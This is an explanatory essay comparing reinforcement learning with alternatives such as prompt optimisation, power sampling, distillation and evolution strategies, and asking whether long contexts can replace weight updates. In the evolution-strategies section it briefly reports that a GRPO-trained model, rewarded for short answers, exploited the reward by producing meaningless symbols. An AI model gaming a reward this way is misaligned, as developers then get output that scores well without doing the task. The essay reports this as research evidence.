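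The compute a base model needs to solve a problem is a more useful standard. A model that succeeds once in a billion attempts can't solve the problem for practical purposes. It would need about 700 million attempts for an even chance of solving it once. At four minutes of chip time each, roughly what an attempt took in Beam's training, this one problem would take about 46 million chip hours, more than six times Beam's entire RL run. Someone would also need an automatic way to find the right answer among the failures.

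Experiments can't distinguish a very small chance of success from zero. If a model fails 1,000 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as about 0.3%. Sun and colleagues made 128 attempts at each puzzle, so failing all of them rules out only chances above about 2% for that puzzle. Their results, and those of Abdulsalam and colleagues, show that RL made rare successes common, but they can't show that the successes were impossible before.

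Whether RL creates an ability or brings one out also depends on whether one counts individual steps or complete solutions. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises the chance for each step to 98%, the model will solve it about 55% of the time. None of the steps is new, but the base model would practically never have produced the complete solution.

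RL can begin with three-step problems, which the base model solves once in eight attempts, and move on to longer ones as the steps become more reliable, so it doesn't have to wait for that one success in a billion. Each update only makes some existing behaviour more frequent, but thousands of updates can lead to behaviour that was out of reach at the start. In Manufactoria, partial credit served as the easier first stage. Training Yuan and colleagues' model with RL only on pairs of functions also made it better at combinations of three and four.

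RL has little to reinforce when a model finds no steps toward a solution. A developer could then train the model to imitate examples of the missing steps, if anyone has them. Yue and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Imitation had widened the range of problems the model could solve, though R1 had learned to write those answers partly through RL.

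## How far models get without reinforcement learning

If a base model can already write most of a good answer, RL may not be the only way to make it produce that answer reliably. Developers can also improve the prompt, change how they sample the model's outputs, train it on solutions from another source, or search for better weights without a policy gradient. Some of these methods have matched or beaten RL in direct comparisons. Whether they avoid RL entirely depends on where the model, examples and scores they use came from.

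### Rewriting the prompt

A prompt with a few examples was an early substitute for chat training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave base models an instruction and as few as three sample exchanges, and the models could then answer users' questions about as well as some versions trained with SFT and RLHF. But much of what chat training adds is style, which a few examples can convey. Harder tasks usually need more specific advice, which someone has to work out first.

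GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, automates the search with a loop that changes only the prompt and leaves the model's weights fixed (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

1. The program takes a prompt from a pool, which at first holds only the original, and tries it on a few training questions.
2. It collects the model's reasoning, the scores, and any explanation that came with them, such as a compiler's error message.
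3. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores better on the same questions, it joins the pool, and the program tests it on a separate validation set.
5. The program chooses the next prompt to revise from those that are best on at least one validation question, favouring prompts that lead on many.

The last step keeps the search from getting stuck. On four tasks, GEPA's method raised the average score by 12 points, compared with 6 points for always revising the prompt with the best overall score.

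One task required a system to search for documents twice before answering. The original prompt for the second search was one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version tells the model to look for whatever the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

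Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Finding evidence about a claim (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Using an outside model without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
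| Mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each task, while GEPA was allowed between 1,839 and 7,051 and used most of them to check candidate prompts. GEPA needs fewer partly because it gets more information from each attempt. It can read an error message that identifies the faulty line of a program, while GRPO receives only the score. GEPA did best where the model lacked a strategy that can be explained in a few sentences, such as how to choose what to search for next. Skill at competition mathematics is harder to write down, and GRPO won by 6 points on that task.

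The RL run was tiny compared with R1-Zero's, so the comparison favours GEPA when there are few attempts but doesn't show which method would win with many. The two methods can also be combined. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports that alternating GEPA with RL beat both RL alone and GEPA followed by RL on a hard version of HoVer.

GEPA needs a way to score answers, as GRPO does, but it uses the scores to select prompts instead of changing weights. Qwen3 8B was also a finished model, and Alibaba had trained it partly on the outputs of larger models that had been through RL. The experiment shows that a better prompt can replace further RL on a particular task. The result may not hold for a model whose training involved no RL, even indirectly, because GEPA relies on the model's ability to follow long instructions and diagnose its own mistakes.

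### Keeping a playbook

Repeatedly rewriting a prompt can erase useful information from it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. A model had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and was scoring 66.7%. At the next revision it condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and its score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

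Their method, ACE, keeps a playbook of short entries and never rewrites the whole text. Each entry has a count of how often it helped or did harm. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second extracts lessons from the result, and a third turns the lessons into new or revised entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes duplicates.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, compared with 46.4% for GEPA. It reached 57.2% even without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. This kind of feedback seems essential. On a task of labelling items in financial documents without such feedback, updating the playbook during the test lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

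Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not compare ACE with RL, and DeepSeek had already used RL on the model. ACE is therefore good evidence that written experience can improve a capable agent, but little evidence about how to produce one. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later method that also lets an agent revise the procedure for writing the playbook, and reports that it needs 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE.

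A medical test shows how much can depend on the quality of the lessons a prompt contains. *From Answers to Policies* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gave GEPA and ACE 50 cases of rare disease to learn from, then tested the resulting prompts on 1,193 others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 19.5% of these cases with the original prompt, 42.3% with GEPA's and 40.8% with ACE's. An earlier system, built from the same 50 cases with clinicians' feedback on the failures, reached 57.5%. GEPA found its final prompt after 86 attempts, and nearly 2,000 more brought no improvement. Both methods' prompts also contained answers to particular practice cases, which don't help with a patient who has a different disease.

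Part of the shortfall seems to come from how the methods investigate failures. Nguyen and colleagues had AI agents follow the clinicians' approach of testing rival explanations for each failure before changing the prompt. This approach scored 59.9% on HoVer using 259 attempts, compared with GEPA's reported 51.7% with the same model and a budget of 7,051 attempts.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

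If RL mostly makes likely answers more likely, a developer might get the same effect by choosing differently among a base model's possible answers. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power α, here 4, and rescaled the results to add up to 1, which gives what is called the power distribution.

The usual way to sharpen a model's output is to lower its temperature. This applies the same operation to one token at a time, so the choice of each token ignores how good its individual continuations are. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A leads to one solution, with a probability of 0.4. Opening B leads to three solutions with a probability of 0.2 each, so B has a total of 0.6. With α = 4, the chance of choosing A is

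Low temperature: 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.16

Power distribution: 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.84

Low temperature favours B because B is the more likely first step, while the power distribution favours A because A leads to the single most likely solution. Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where a plausible first step can commit a model to a poor line of argument.

Calculating the power distribution exactly would require adding up every possible text, so they used an approximate method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The new version x′ replaces the old version x with probability

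min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)])

Here p is the base model's probability for a text, and q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. The program therefore tends to keep more likely texts, but it sometimes accepts a less likely one, which helps it escape a poor start. After ten such trials, the model adds another block. The program never checks whether the answer is right.

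The table shows Karan and Du's results for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the GRPO version only on mathematics, so the other two columns test whether that training also helped outside mathematics.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
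| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling's results are striking for a method that uses no training and no reward, but low temperature alone achieves about two-thirds of GRPO's improvement in mathematics, and power sampling achieves 87%. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO came with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is not a base model. It scored 73.2% on HumanEval with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO. It had scored 21.3% before GRPO, so the RL training had made it worse at programming.

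Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues, who had measured how few tokens RL changes, tested it with the same settings and a longer limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500 it beat ordinary sampling at a moderately low temperature by 2 to 4 points, but RL was still far ahead. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% with power sampling, 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 16.7% when it always chose the most likely token, compared with 23.1% after RL. Across the AIME problems, power sampling raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is very predictable, so a method that favors probable text may produce more repetition.

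*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that best-of-N, a simpler method that draws several answers and keeps one, often does as well as power sampling or better. It also reports that a more accurate sharpening method scored lower in mathematics than a cruder one on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (43.6% against 46.6%), but gave the best results of any method on the stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Sharpening therefore seems to help only when a model's most likely answers tend to be right.

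Sharpening adds no information about the world, so it can't correct a model that is confidently mistaken. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over many others. Sharpening by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling cuts the right answer's share to about 6%. A reward for correct answers would raise that share, since it would reinforce the right answer whenever the model gave it.

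The method also takes a lot of compute to run. Producing an answer of T tokens requires generating about 10T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as normal, which is 8.8 times for the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens. With the same settings, a task of 100,000 tokens would require about 1,300 times as many. Larger blocks would reduce this but make the approximation harder. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) saves compute by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain. But unlike RL training, which a developer does once, the extra sampling has to be repeated for every answer.

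The evidence that power sampling works without RL is stronger than for the other methods here. Two of the three models Karan and Du started with were base models, and the procedure uses no scores or examples. The main doubt is that the pretraining text may include writing by models trained with RL.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, often works better than applying RL to a small model directly. DeepSeek tried both methods on 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The distilled model, trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with R1's help, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the model trained with RL.

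Much smaller models benefit too. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. With no RL of its own, it solved 80.9% of MATH-500, slightly more than the 78.5% scored by Karan and Du's GRPO model, which has nearly five times as many weights. Training the small model with GRPO raised its score to 84.8%.

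A few examples can be enough if the model already has most of the knowledge it needs. In early 2025, the model s1 learned to reason at length from 1,000 worked solutions and roughly doubled its starting model's score on AIME 2024. But those solutions came from a version of Google's Gemini that had already learned to reason at length, just as DeepSeek's solutions came from R1. In these cases the student was trained without RL, but on solutions from a teacher that had been trained with it.

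The same is probably true of coding agents. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing 500 real problems in Python software, each of which may take dozens of steps. *SWE-Lego* (2026) tested how far SFT alone could go, using records of stronger agents at work. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) list results for other open models of similar size.

| Model | Training method | Problems solved |
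|---|---|---|
| SWE-Dev-32B | RL | 36.6% |
| DeepSWE-32B-Preview | RL | 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | SFT | 52.6% |
| SWE-Swiss-32B | SFT, then RL | 58.0% |
| SWE-Master-32B | SFT, then RL | 61.4% |
| SWE-TRACE-30B | SFT, then RL | 63.5% |

In the table, SFT alone beat RL alone, and the combination beat both. But the models also differ in their starting points and in the software around them, so the table can't isolate the effect of RL. The version of SWE-Master with 4 billion weights allows a closer comparison. The figures in *SWE-TRACE* imply that it solved 27.6% of the problems after SFT alone and 33.4% after SFT and RL. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes training the larger version with SFT on about 60,000 examples before RL began.

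These results support using RL as a finishing stage, but they also show that imitation can supply most of an agent's skill once good records exist. People could write such records without RL, but they seldom write down every command, dead end and correction in a long piece of work, and paying experts to do it is slow. Developers usually train on a model's successful attempts instead, as in rejection fine-tuning, so they still use a reward to select the data even though the training is imitation.

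### Searching for better weights at random

Evolution strategies (ES) change a model's weights without calculating a policy gradient. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) got ES to work on language models with only 30 trial models at a time. Researchers had long assumed ES would be hopeless for language models, since a random search has billions of directions to explore.

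1. The algorithm makes N copies of the model and adds a small random change, ε_n, to the weights of each.
2. Each copy answers the training questions, and a program gives it an overall reward.
3. The algorithm compares each copy's reward with the others, as GRPO does, to get a standard score, Z_n.
4. It updates the original weights by θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Z_n ε_n, where α now sets the size of the step, and the cycle repeats.

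If copies of the model with a higher value for some weight tend to score well, the algorithm increases that weight. It doesn't need to calculate how much each token contributed to the score. It also uses less memory because it doesn't trace errors backwards through the network.

Qiu and colleagues tested ES on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. ES raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES but never exceeded 0.5% with RL.

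Later comparisons are less favourable to ES. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared ES and GRPO on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases, usually by a few points. On Countdown, their version of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO, while Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% and at most 14.8%, respectively, for the same model. The set-ups differ, but GRPO's score rose far more than ES's, so the original RL runs may have been poor.

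Ba and colleagues gave the two methods equal computation. GRPO brought larger average gains with one attempt per problem, while ES did better with 32 attempts, where models trained with RL often do worse than the models they started from. On four mathematics tests, for example, the small model distilled from R1 averaged 47.7% with one attempt, which rose to 52.9% after GRPO and 49.9% after ES. With 32 attempts, the average was 78.0% after GRPO and 78.9% after ES.

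It is unclear how much evolution strategies (ES) damage a model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on a test of common sense drop by about 10% as training on Countdown continued. Ba and colleagues found other abilities mostly intact, and suspect that the earlier model had overfitted to its training set of only 200 examples. ES has also begun to scale. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) greatly reduced the computation needed to make the random changes, and Kaya and Hashemi applied a refined version to models with up to 14 billion weights in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026).

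Fine-tuning with evolution strategies (ES) is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in the sense of a training method, although the subtitle of Qiu and colleagues' paper calls it "beyond reinforcement learning". ES and RL both use scored attempts to change the model's weights, and Ba and colleagues write a single objective for both, the average reward of the model's answers. The two methods differ in how they explore and how they calculate the update. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains that RL looks for improvements by changing the probabilities of actions, while ES searches directly among possible weights.

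Like RL, ES requires someone to supply tasks and a reliable way to score them, and it learns nothing if all 30 copies get the same score. It may be less prone than GRPO to exploiting flaws in the reward. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded one model for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for drifting from the original model. ES did not, even without the penalty. That is a single task, but it suggests that the choice of algorithm can affect safety even when the reward is the same. If ES eventually replaces GRPO, developers will have shown that they can do without policy gradients, but they will still be training on reward.

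### Small models and short tasks

Most of the direct comparisons with RL used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and many started from versions already trained to follow instructions. The tests of ACE and of rare-disease diagnosis used much larger models, but those models came from companies that train with RL, and neither test included an RL-trained model for comparison. The RL runs were also small compared with those for R1-Zero and Beam, and a substitute that beats a small run on a small model could easily lose to a large run.

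The tasks were short as well. A Countdown answer is one line of arithmetic, and even the AIME tests allowed only 8,192 tokens. SWE-bench Verified is the closest to a real job. On it, the best model trained only by imitation scored 5 to 11 points lower than similar models that also had RL training, even though it had learned from stronger agents.

None of these studies produced a system free of RL that matches a frontier model on long tasks. This is some evidence that RL is needed, since companies have a strong financial incentive to find a cheaper route. But the evidence is not strong, because nobody seems to have made a serious attempt at the scale of a frontier model. That would take many detailed records of people doing long pieces of work and a large base model with no trace of RL in its training text, which Lambert doubts still exists. Any model used to rewrite the base model's prompts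 would also have to be free of RL.

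## Can a long context replace changes to the weights?

Better prompts and playbooks let a model with fixed weights benefit from experience, but only from as much as its context can hold. People who start a new job keep learning for months, and what they learn stays with them. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability. A language model begins each conversation with no memory of the last one, unless software saves notes and adds them to the prompt.

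### Six months in a context window

Patel's June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, sets out the optimistic case before arguing against it. New employees often take six months or more to become productive on balance. If a model could fit those six months into its context, it could learn the job without any change to its weights. On this view, it doesn't matter that models are about a million times less sample-efficient than people during training, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The model's ability to learn within a session matters more, and it has been improving with more RL.

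How long the context window would need to be depends on what the model has to remember. Patel notes that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so six months of working days on video, or roughly 1,000 hours, would take about a billion. If a million tokens is days or weeks of reading, as Amodei estimates, six months of reading would take only tens of millions.

Software can reduce how much the context window must hold at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the usual methods, such as searching stored documents for relevant passages, loading a file of instructions at the start of each session, and summarising earlier work when the window fills. With Context-Folding, an agent handles each subtask separately and keeps only a summary of the result, so it needs about a tenth as much active context. The essay compares such a system to a patient with amnesia who relies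 on notebooks. It also presents the case that notebooks might be enough, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings.

Patel doubts that people can build up a skill by passing on notes. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another beginner. The next student can learn from the notes which mistakes to avoid, but still has to practice. The analogy works better for physical skills than for office work, where much of what a new employee learns is information that someone could write down.

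### A textbook on an unknown subject

In forum discussions in 2026, critics raised a more fundamental objection, which would apply even to an unlimited context window.

1. A learning algorithm such as AlphaZero's improves by changing its weights a very large number of times, and each change builds on earlier ones. People's brains also change as they learn.
2. Suppose a transformer learns to imitate such a learner, and its developers then freeze its weights. It now has to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its context.
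3. As critics of algorithm distillation also pointed out, a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another before each output. A layer can use what lower layers worked out about earlier tokens, but not what higher layers worked out.
4. Difficult subjects consist of concepts that depend on other concepts. If none of them is in the weights, the model has to work its way up through them within those few layers, and start again for every token.
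5. The model therefore can't understand a field that was missing from its training, even with a complete textbook in its context.

The critics illustrate this with linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers that transform vectors). They imagine a developer who trains a model on text from which all linear algebra has been removed, along with everything that depends on it, and then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. They predict that the model could not answer difficult questions that the books don't cover or develop the subject further.

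The example of eigenvectors shows why it might be hard for a long context to replace changes to the weights. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses without otherwise changing its direction. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix does can't follow this definition, and later chapters of a linear algebra textbook assume the reader understands eigenvectors. A student with the same textbook would also be lost at first, but after some weeks the early chapters would seem obvious and the later ones would start to make sense. Critics argue that the notes she took along the way help her only because her brain has changed in the meantime. If she could send them back to herself on the first day, they would be little more use than the textbook.

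The critics argue that activations can't stand in for weight updates when learning takes months or years. They accept that activations can stand in for a few updates, as von Oswald and colleagues showed with gradient descent, and perhaps for what a person learns in a minute. They also accept that an imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the learning algorithm itself and run it.

As evidence, they point out that companies spend billions of dollars on training data, and that models do worse on unusual private software than on familiar kinds. Both facts fit the argument but support it only weakly. Companies would also buy training data if learning from context were possible but slower or more expensive, and people do worse on unfamiliar software too.

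The limit on successive steps comes from the transformer's number of layers, so it applies whether the model was trained by RL or by imitation. A recurrent network, which carries its memory forward from each step to the next, doesn't have this limit even if it learns by imitation. If the argument is right, it shows that developers need weight updates or a different architecture, but it gives no reason to prefer reward as the training signal.

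### Does writing things down remove the limit?

The main reply is again that language models can reason in writing. Each token the model writes goes back into the bottom layer, so the top layer's results can influence the next round of computation. A model with 80 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to 800,000 layers of computation in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation, and use that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors.

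Defenders add that stored activations can play the same role as updated weights. As a transformer reads, it saves some of its activations for each token in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache and the weights are both sets of numbers that affect the model's next token. In the earlier regression example, attending to two stored examples gave exactly the same prediction as changing the weight w would have.

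The critics answer that the model's written reasoning is only more text, like a few extra pages in a good textbook that already explains that a matrix transforms vectors. For each new token, the model still has to turn unfamiliar words into something useful in a single pass through its layers. They doubt that any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. A token also carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so the model has to reduce the result of a long computation to one token and then interpret that token from scratch.

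One defender agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought that further training might change this. RL could reward a model for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, and for noticing when it hasn't understood something and trying a different explanation. He conceded that RL would teach this inefficiently. He also argued that AI systems may not need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, because they already know the relevant fields.

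The critics' answer seems too strong for tasks that consist of following new rules. A model can multiply two matrices by applying a written rule to one pair of numbers at a time, using only ordinary arithmetic, and writing down each result for the next step. It never has to grasp the whole subject in one pass. The argument is more convincing for choosing which theorem to try to prove or which definition would be useful. People seem to need long familiarity with a subject to make these choices well, and they are hard to reduce to written rules.

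### Tests with unfamiliar material

Nobody seems to have run the linear algebra experiment, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a similar one in *Introducing talkie*. They trained language models on English text from before 1931, which predates digital computers, and tested whether the models could write Python programs. The prompt contained a few examples of Python functions, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though the larger pre-1931 models did somewhat better than the smaller ones.

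Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions.

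The critics would expect this result, but the test was hard for other reasons. The main model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and a context window of only 2,048 tokens, according to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, which is too small to hold a Python textbook. Its training text was also full of scanning errors, which make learning much less efficient. A large modern model that could reason at length with a whole manual in its context would be a much better test, but training one would require far more old text.

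CL-bench tests newer and larger models on material that experts invented, altered or took from obscure sources. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 contexts, including legal systems, product manuals and experimental data, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Ten leading models from late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the contexts, fewer than 1% of tasks were solvable, so the models did learn something from them.

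The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. Tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 25% of such tasks. In one task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a drone delivery using the manual for a fictional control system. It correctly refused to use a command that wasn't in the manual, but it got no credit because it left out a required request for airspace.

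Models did best where they could look up and apply explicit provisions. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of tasks about regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those about new mathematical systems. Models solved an average of 11.8% of tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working in a simulated environment. These results fit the distinction between following rules and developing a subject, although mathematics and discovery may simply be harder for everyone.

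Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. But in more than half of their failures, the models had ignored something in the context, and at least a third of failures involved format mistakes. Better training could correct many of these errors without any change to the weights during use. The scores are about a year old, so they are better evidence of which tasks are difficult than of what current models can do.

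All the models for which Dou and colleagues report results by length also did worse as the input grew. Amodei has suggested that such declines occur when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it handles in use. Patel takes this remark as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not transfer to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

### How much memory a context needs

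Patel's main objection to relying on context is that it takes too much memory. He uses Meta's Llama 3 70B as an example. For every token in the context, each of its 80 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers, and each number takes up 2 bytes:

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

This is 320 KB, or about 2.6 million bits. In training, by contrast, the model had to fit what it learned from 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

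(70 billion × 16) / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The model therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage for a token in its context as for a token in its training data.

Storing months or years of experience in an ordinary cache would take far more memory than the model's weights do. The weights take up 140 GB, and the cache for about 430,000 tokens takes up the same amount. Six months of text, at 30 million tokens, would need nearly 10 terabytes. Thousands of users can share one set of weights, but each would need a separate cache.

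However, the calculation doesn't show that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in its context as from a token in training. The model can rebuild the cache from the text, which contains at most 17 bits per token, and by that measure the ratio is closer to 230. The figure of 0.075 bits also doesn't mean that training discards nearly everything of value, because much of the training text is repetitive and a general rule can replace many examples. The calculation also assumes the standard design of one model. Patel mentions methods that compress the cache or use only parts of it, and he doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle.

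His other reasons for changing the weights don't depend on the size of the cache. He thinks compression is part of learning, because people who remember everything in detail can find it hard to see general patterns. Learning that stays in one user's context also doesn't help anyone else. Patel estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and the models don't improve from this use, even though it reveals the mistakes they make in real work.

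### Notes and weight updates compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of adapting a model to a series of changing tasks. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, change only the text in the prompt. The others include supervised fine-tuning, RL with GRPO, and SDFT, which is fine-tuning that also pulls the model towards its own earlier predictions. Most experiments used Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning.

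In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. GEPA quickly raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the prompt was revised for biology. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

Another experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers also tested the model on unchanged facts, to see whether learning the new ones made it worse on those. GEPA did best on the changed facts, since it could write them into the prompt, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that change the weights, improving on the changed facts without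 a matching loss on the unchanged ones.

The results differed again when the task was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The reports contain only faint clues, and much of the outcome is chance. GRPO got worse, apparently because it reinforced lucky guesses, and GEPA also did worse on later years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but by then few future years were left to test.

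Notes worked better in a simulated Gmail, where an agent had to complete steps that depended on one another, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger agent's records raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0%. Both methods still failed on most ten-step tasks.

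The researchers conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. This conclusion is fair for the methods they tested, but GEPA and ACE carry a short text from one stage to the next, while a long context could keep the complete record. A small model is also likely to be worse than a large one at writing useful notes and following them. The experiments are therefore a better test of short notes than of the very long context windows in Patel's optimistic case.

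### Moving what was learned into the weights

Context and weight updates can also work together. A model can learn something quickly in its context, and training can then transfer it to the weights. Patel prefers to do this through on-policy self-distillation, in which the same model acts as both teacher and student.

1. The teacher has the whole of a long working session in its context. The student has the same weights but sees only the task.
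2. The student attempts the task.
3. For each token of the attempt, the procedure compares the probabilities that the student gave to the possible next tokens with those that the teacher gives.
4. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the session revealed that a firm's invoices go to Lena and not to the accounts department. Where the next word is the recipient, the teacher gives "Lena" a probability of 0.9 and "accounts" 0.1, while the student has these the other way round. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log₂(q/p). Here it is

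0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

Training changes nothing at words where the student and teacher agree. The student therefore learns where the invoices go without memorising the emails that mentioned it, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a transcript of the session would teach it to memorise those emails. The student also gets feedback on every token, as a general model does when it learns from specialists.

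Patel acknowledges that if the student makes a mistake early on, the rest of its attempt follows from the mistake, and the teacher's probabilities for those later tokens are of little use. One remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onwards. Patel also hopes that self-distillation will leave the model's other knowledge intact. SDFT's poor results on unchanged facts suggest that it may not, although the teacher in that experiment used the model's previous weights and had no session in its context.

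Self-distillation still requires a training run for each thing the model learns. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, replace that run with a second network, called a hypernetwork, which reads a document and directly produces a change to the model's weights. The change takes the form of a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W and leaves W itself frozen:

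W′ = W + αBA

The number α sets the size of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 needs 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536. The hypernetwork learns from a very large number of documents, each with questions and the answers the model gives when it can see the text. It is trained to produce adapters that lead the model to give the same answers without the text.

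On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, a model with 2 billion weights achieved 82.5% of the score with the adapter that it achieved with the passage in its context. Producing the adapter took less than a second, while ordinary distillation took over 100 seconds and gave worse results. Charakorn and colleagues also hid a four-digit number in long documents. The adapted model nearly always recalled it from documents of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the length of the model's context window.

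For a document of 128,000 tokens, the adapter needed less than 50 MB of extra memory, compared with more than 12 GB for reading the text directly. Much of this saving was possible because the model needed only one number from the document, so the size of the cache was a poor measure of how much there was to learn. The adapter also saves time, but reading the text directly was still more accurate on ordinary questions.

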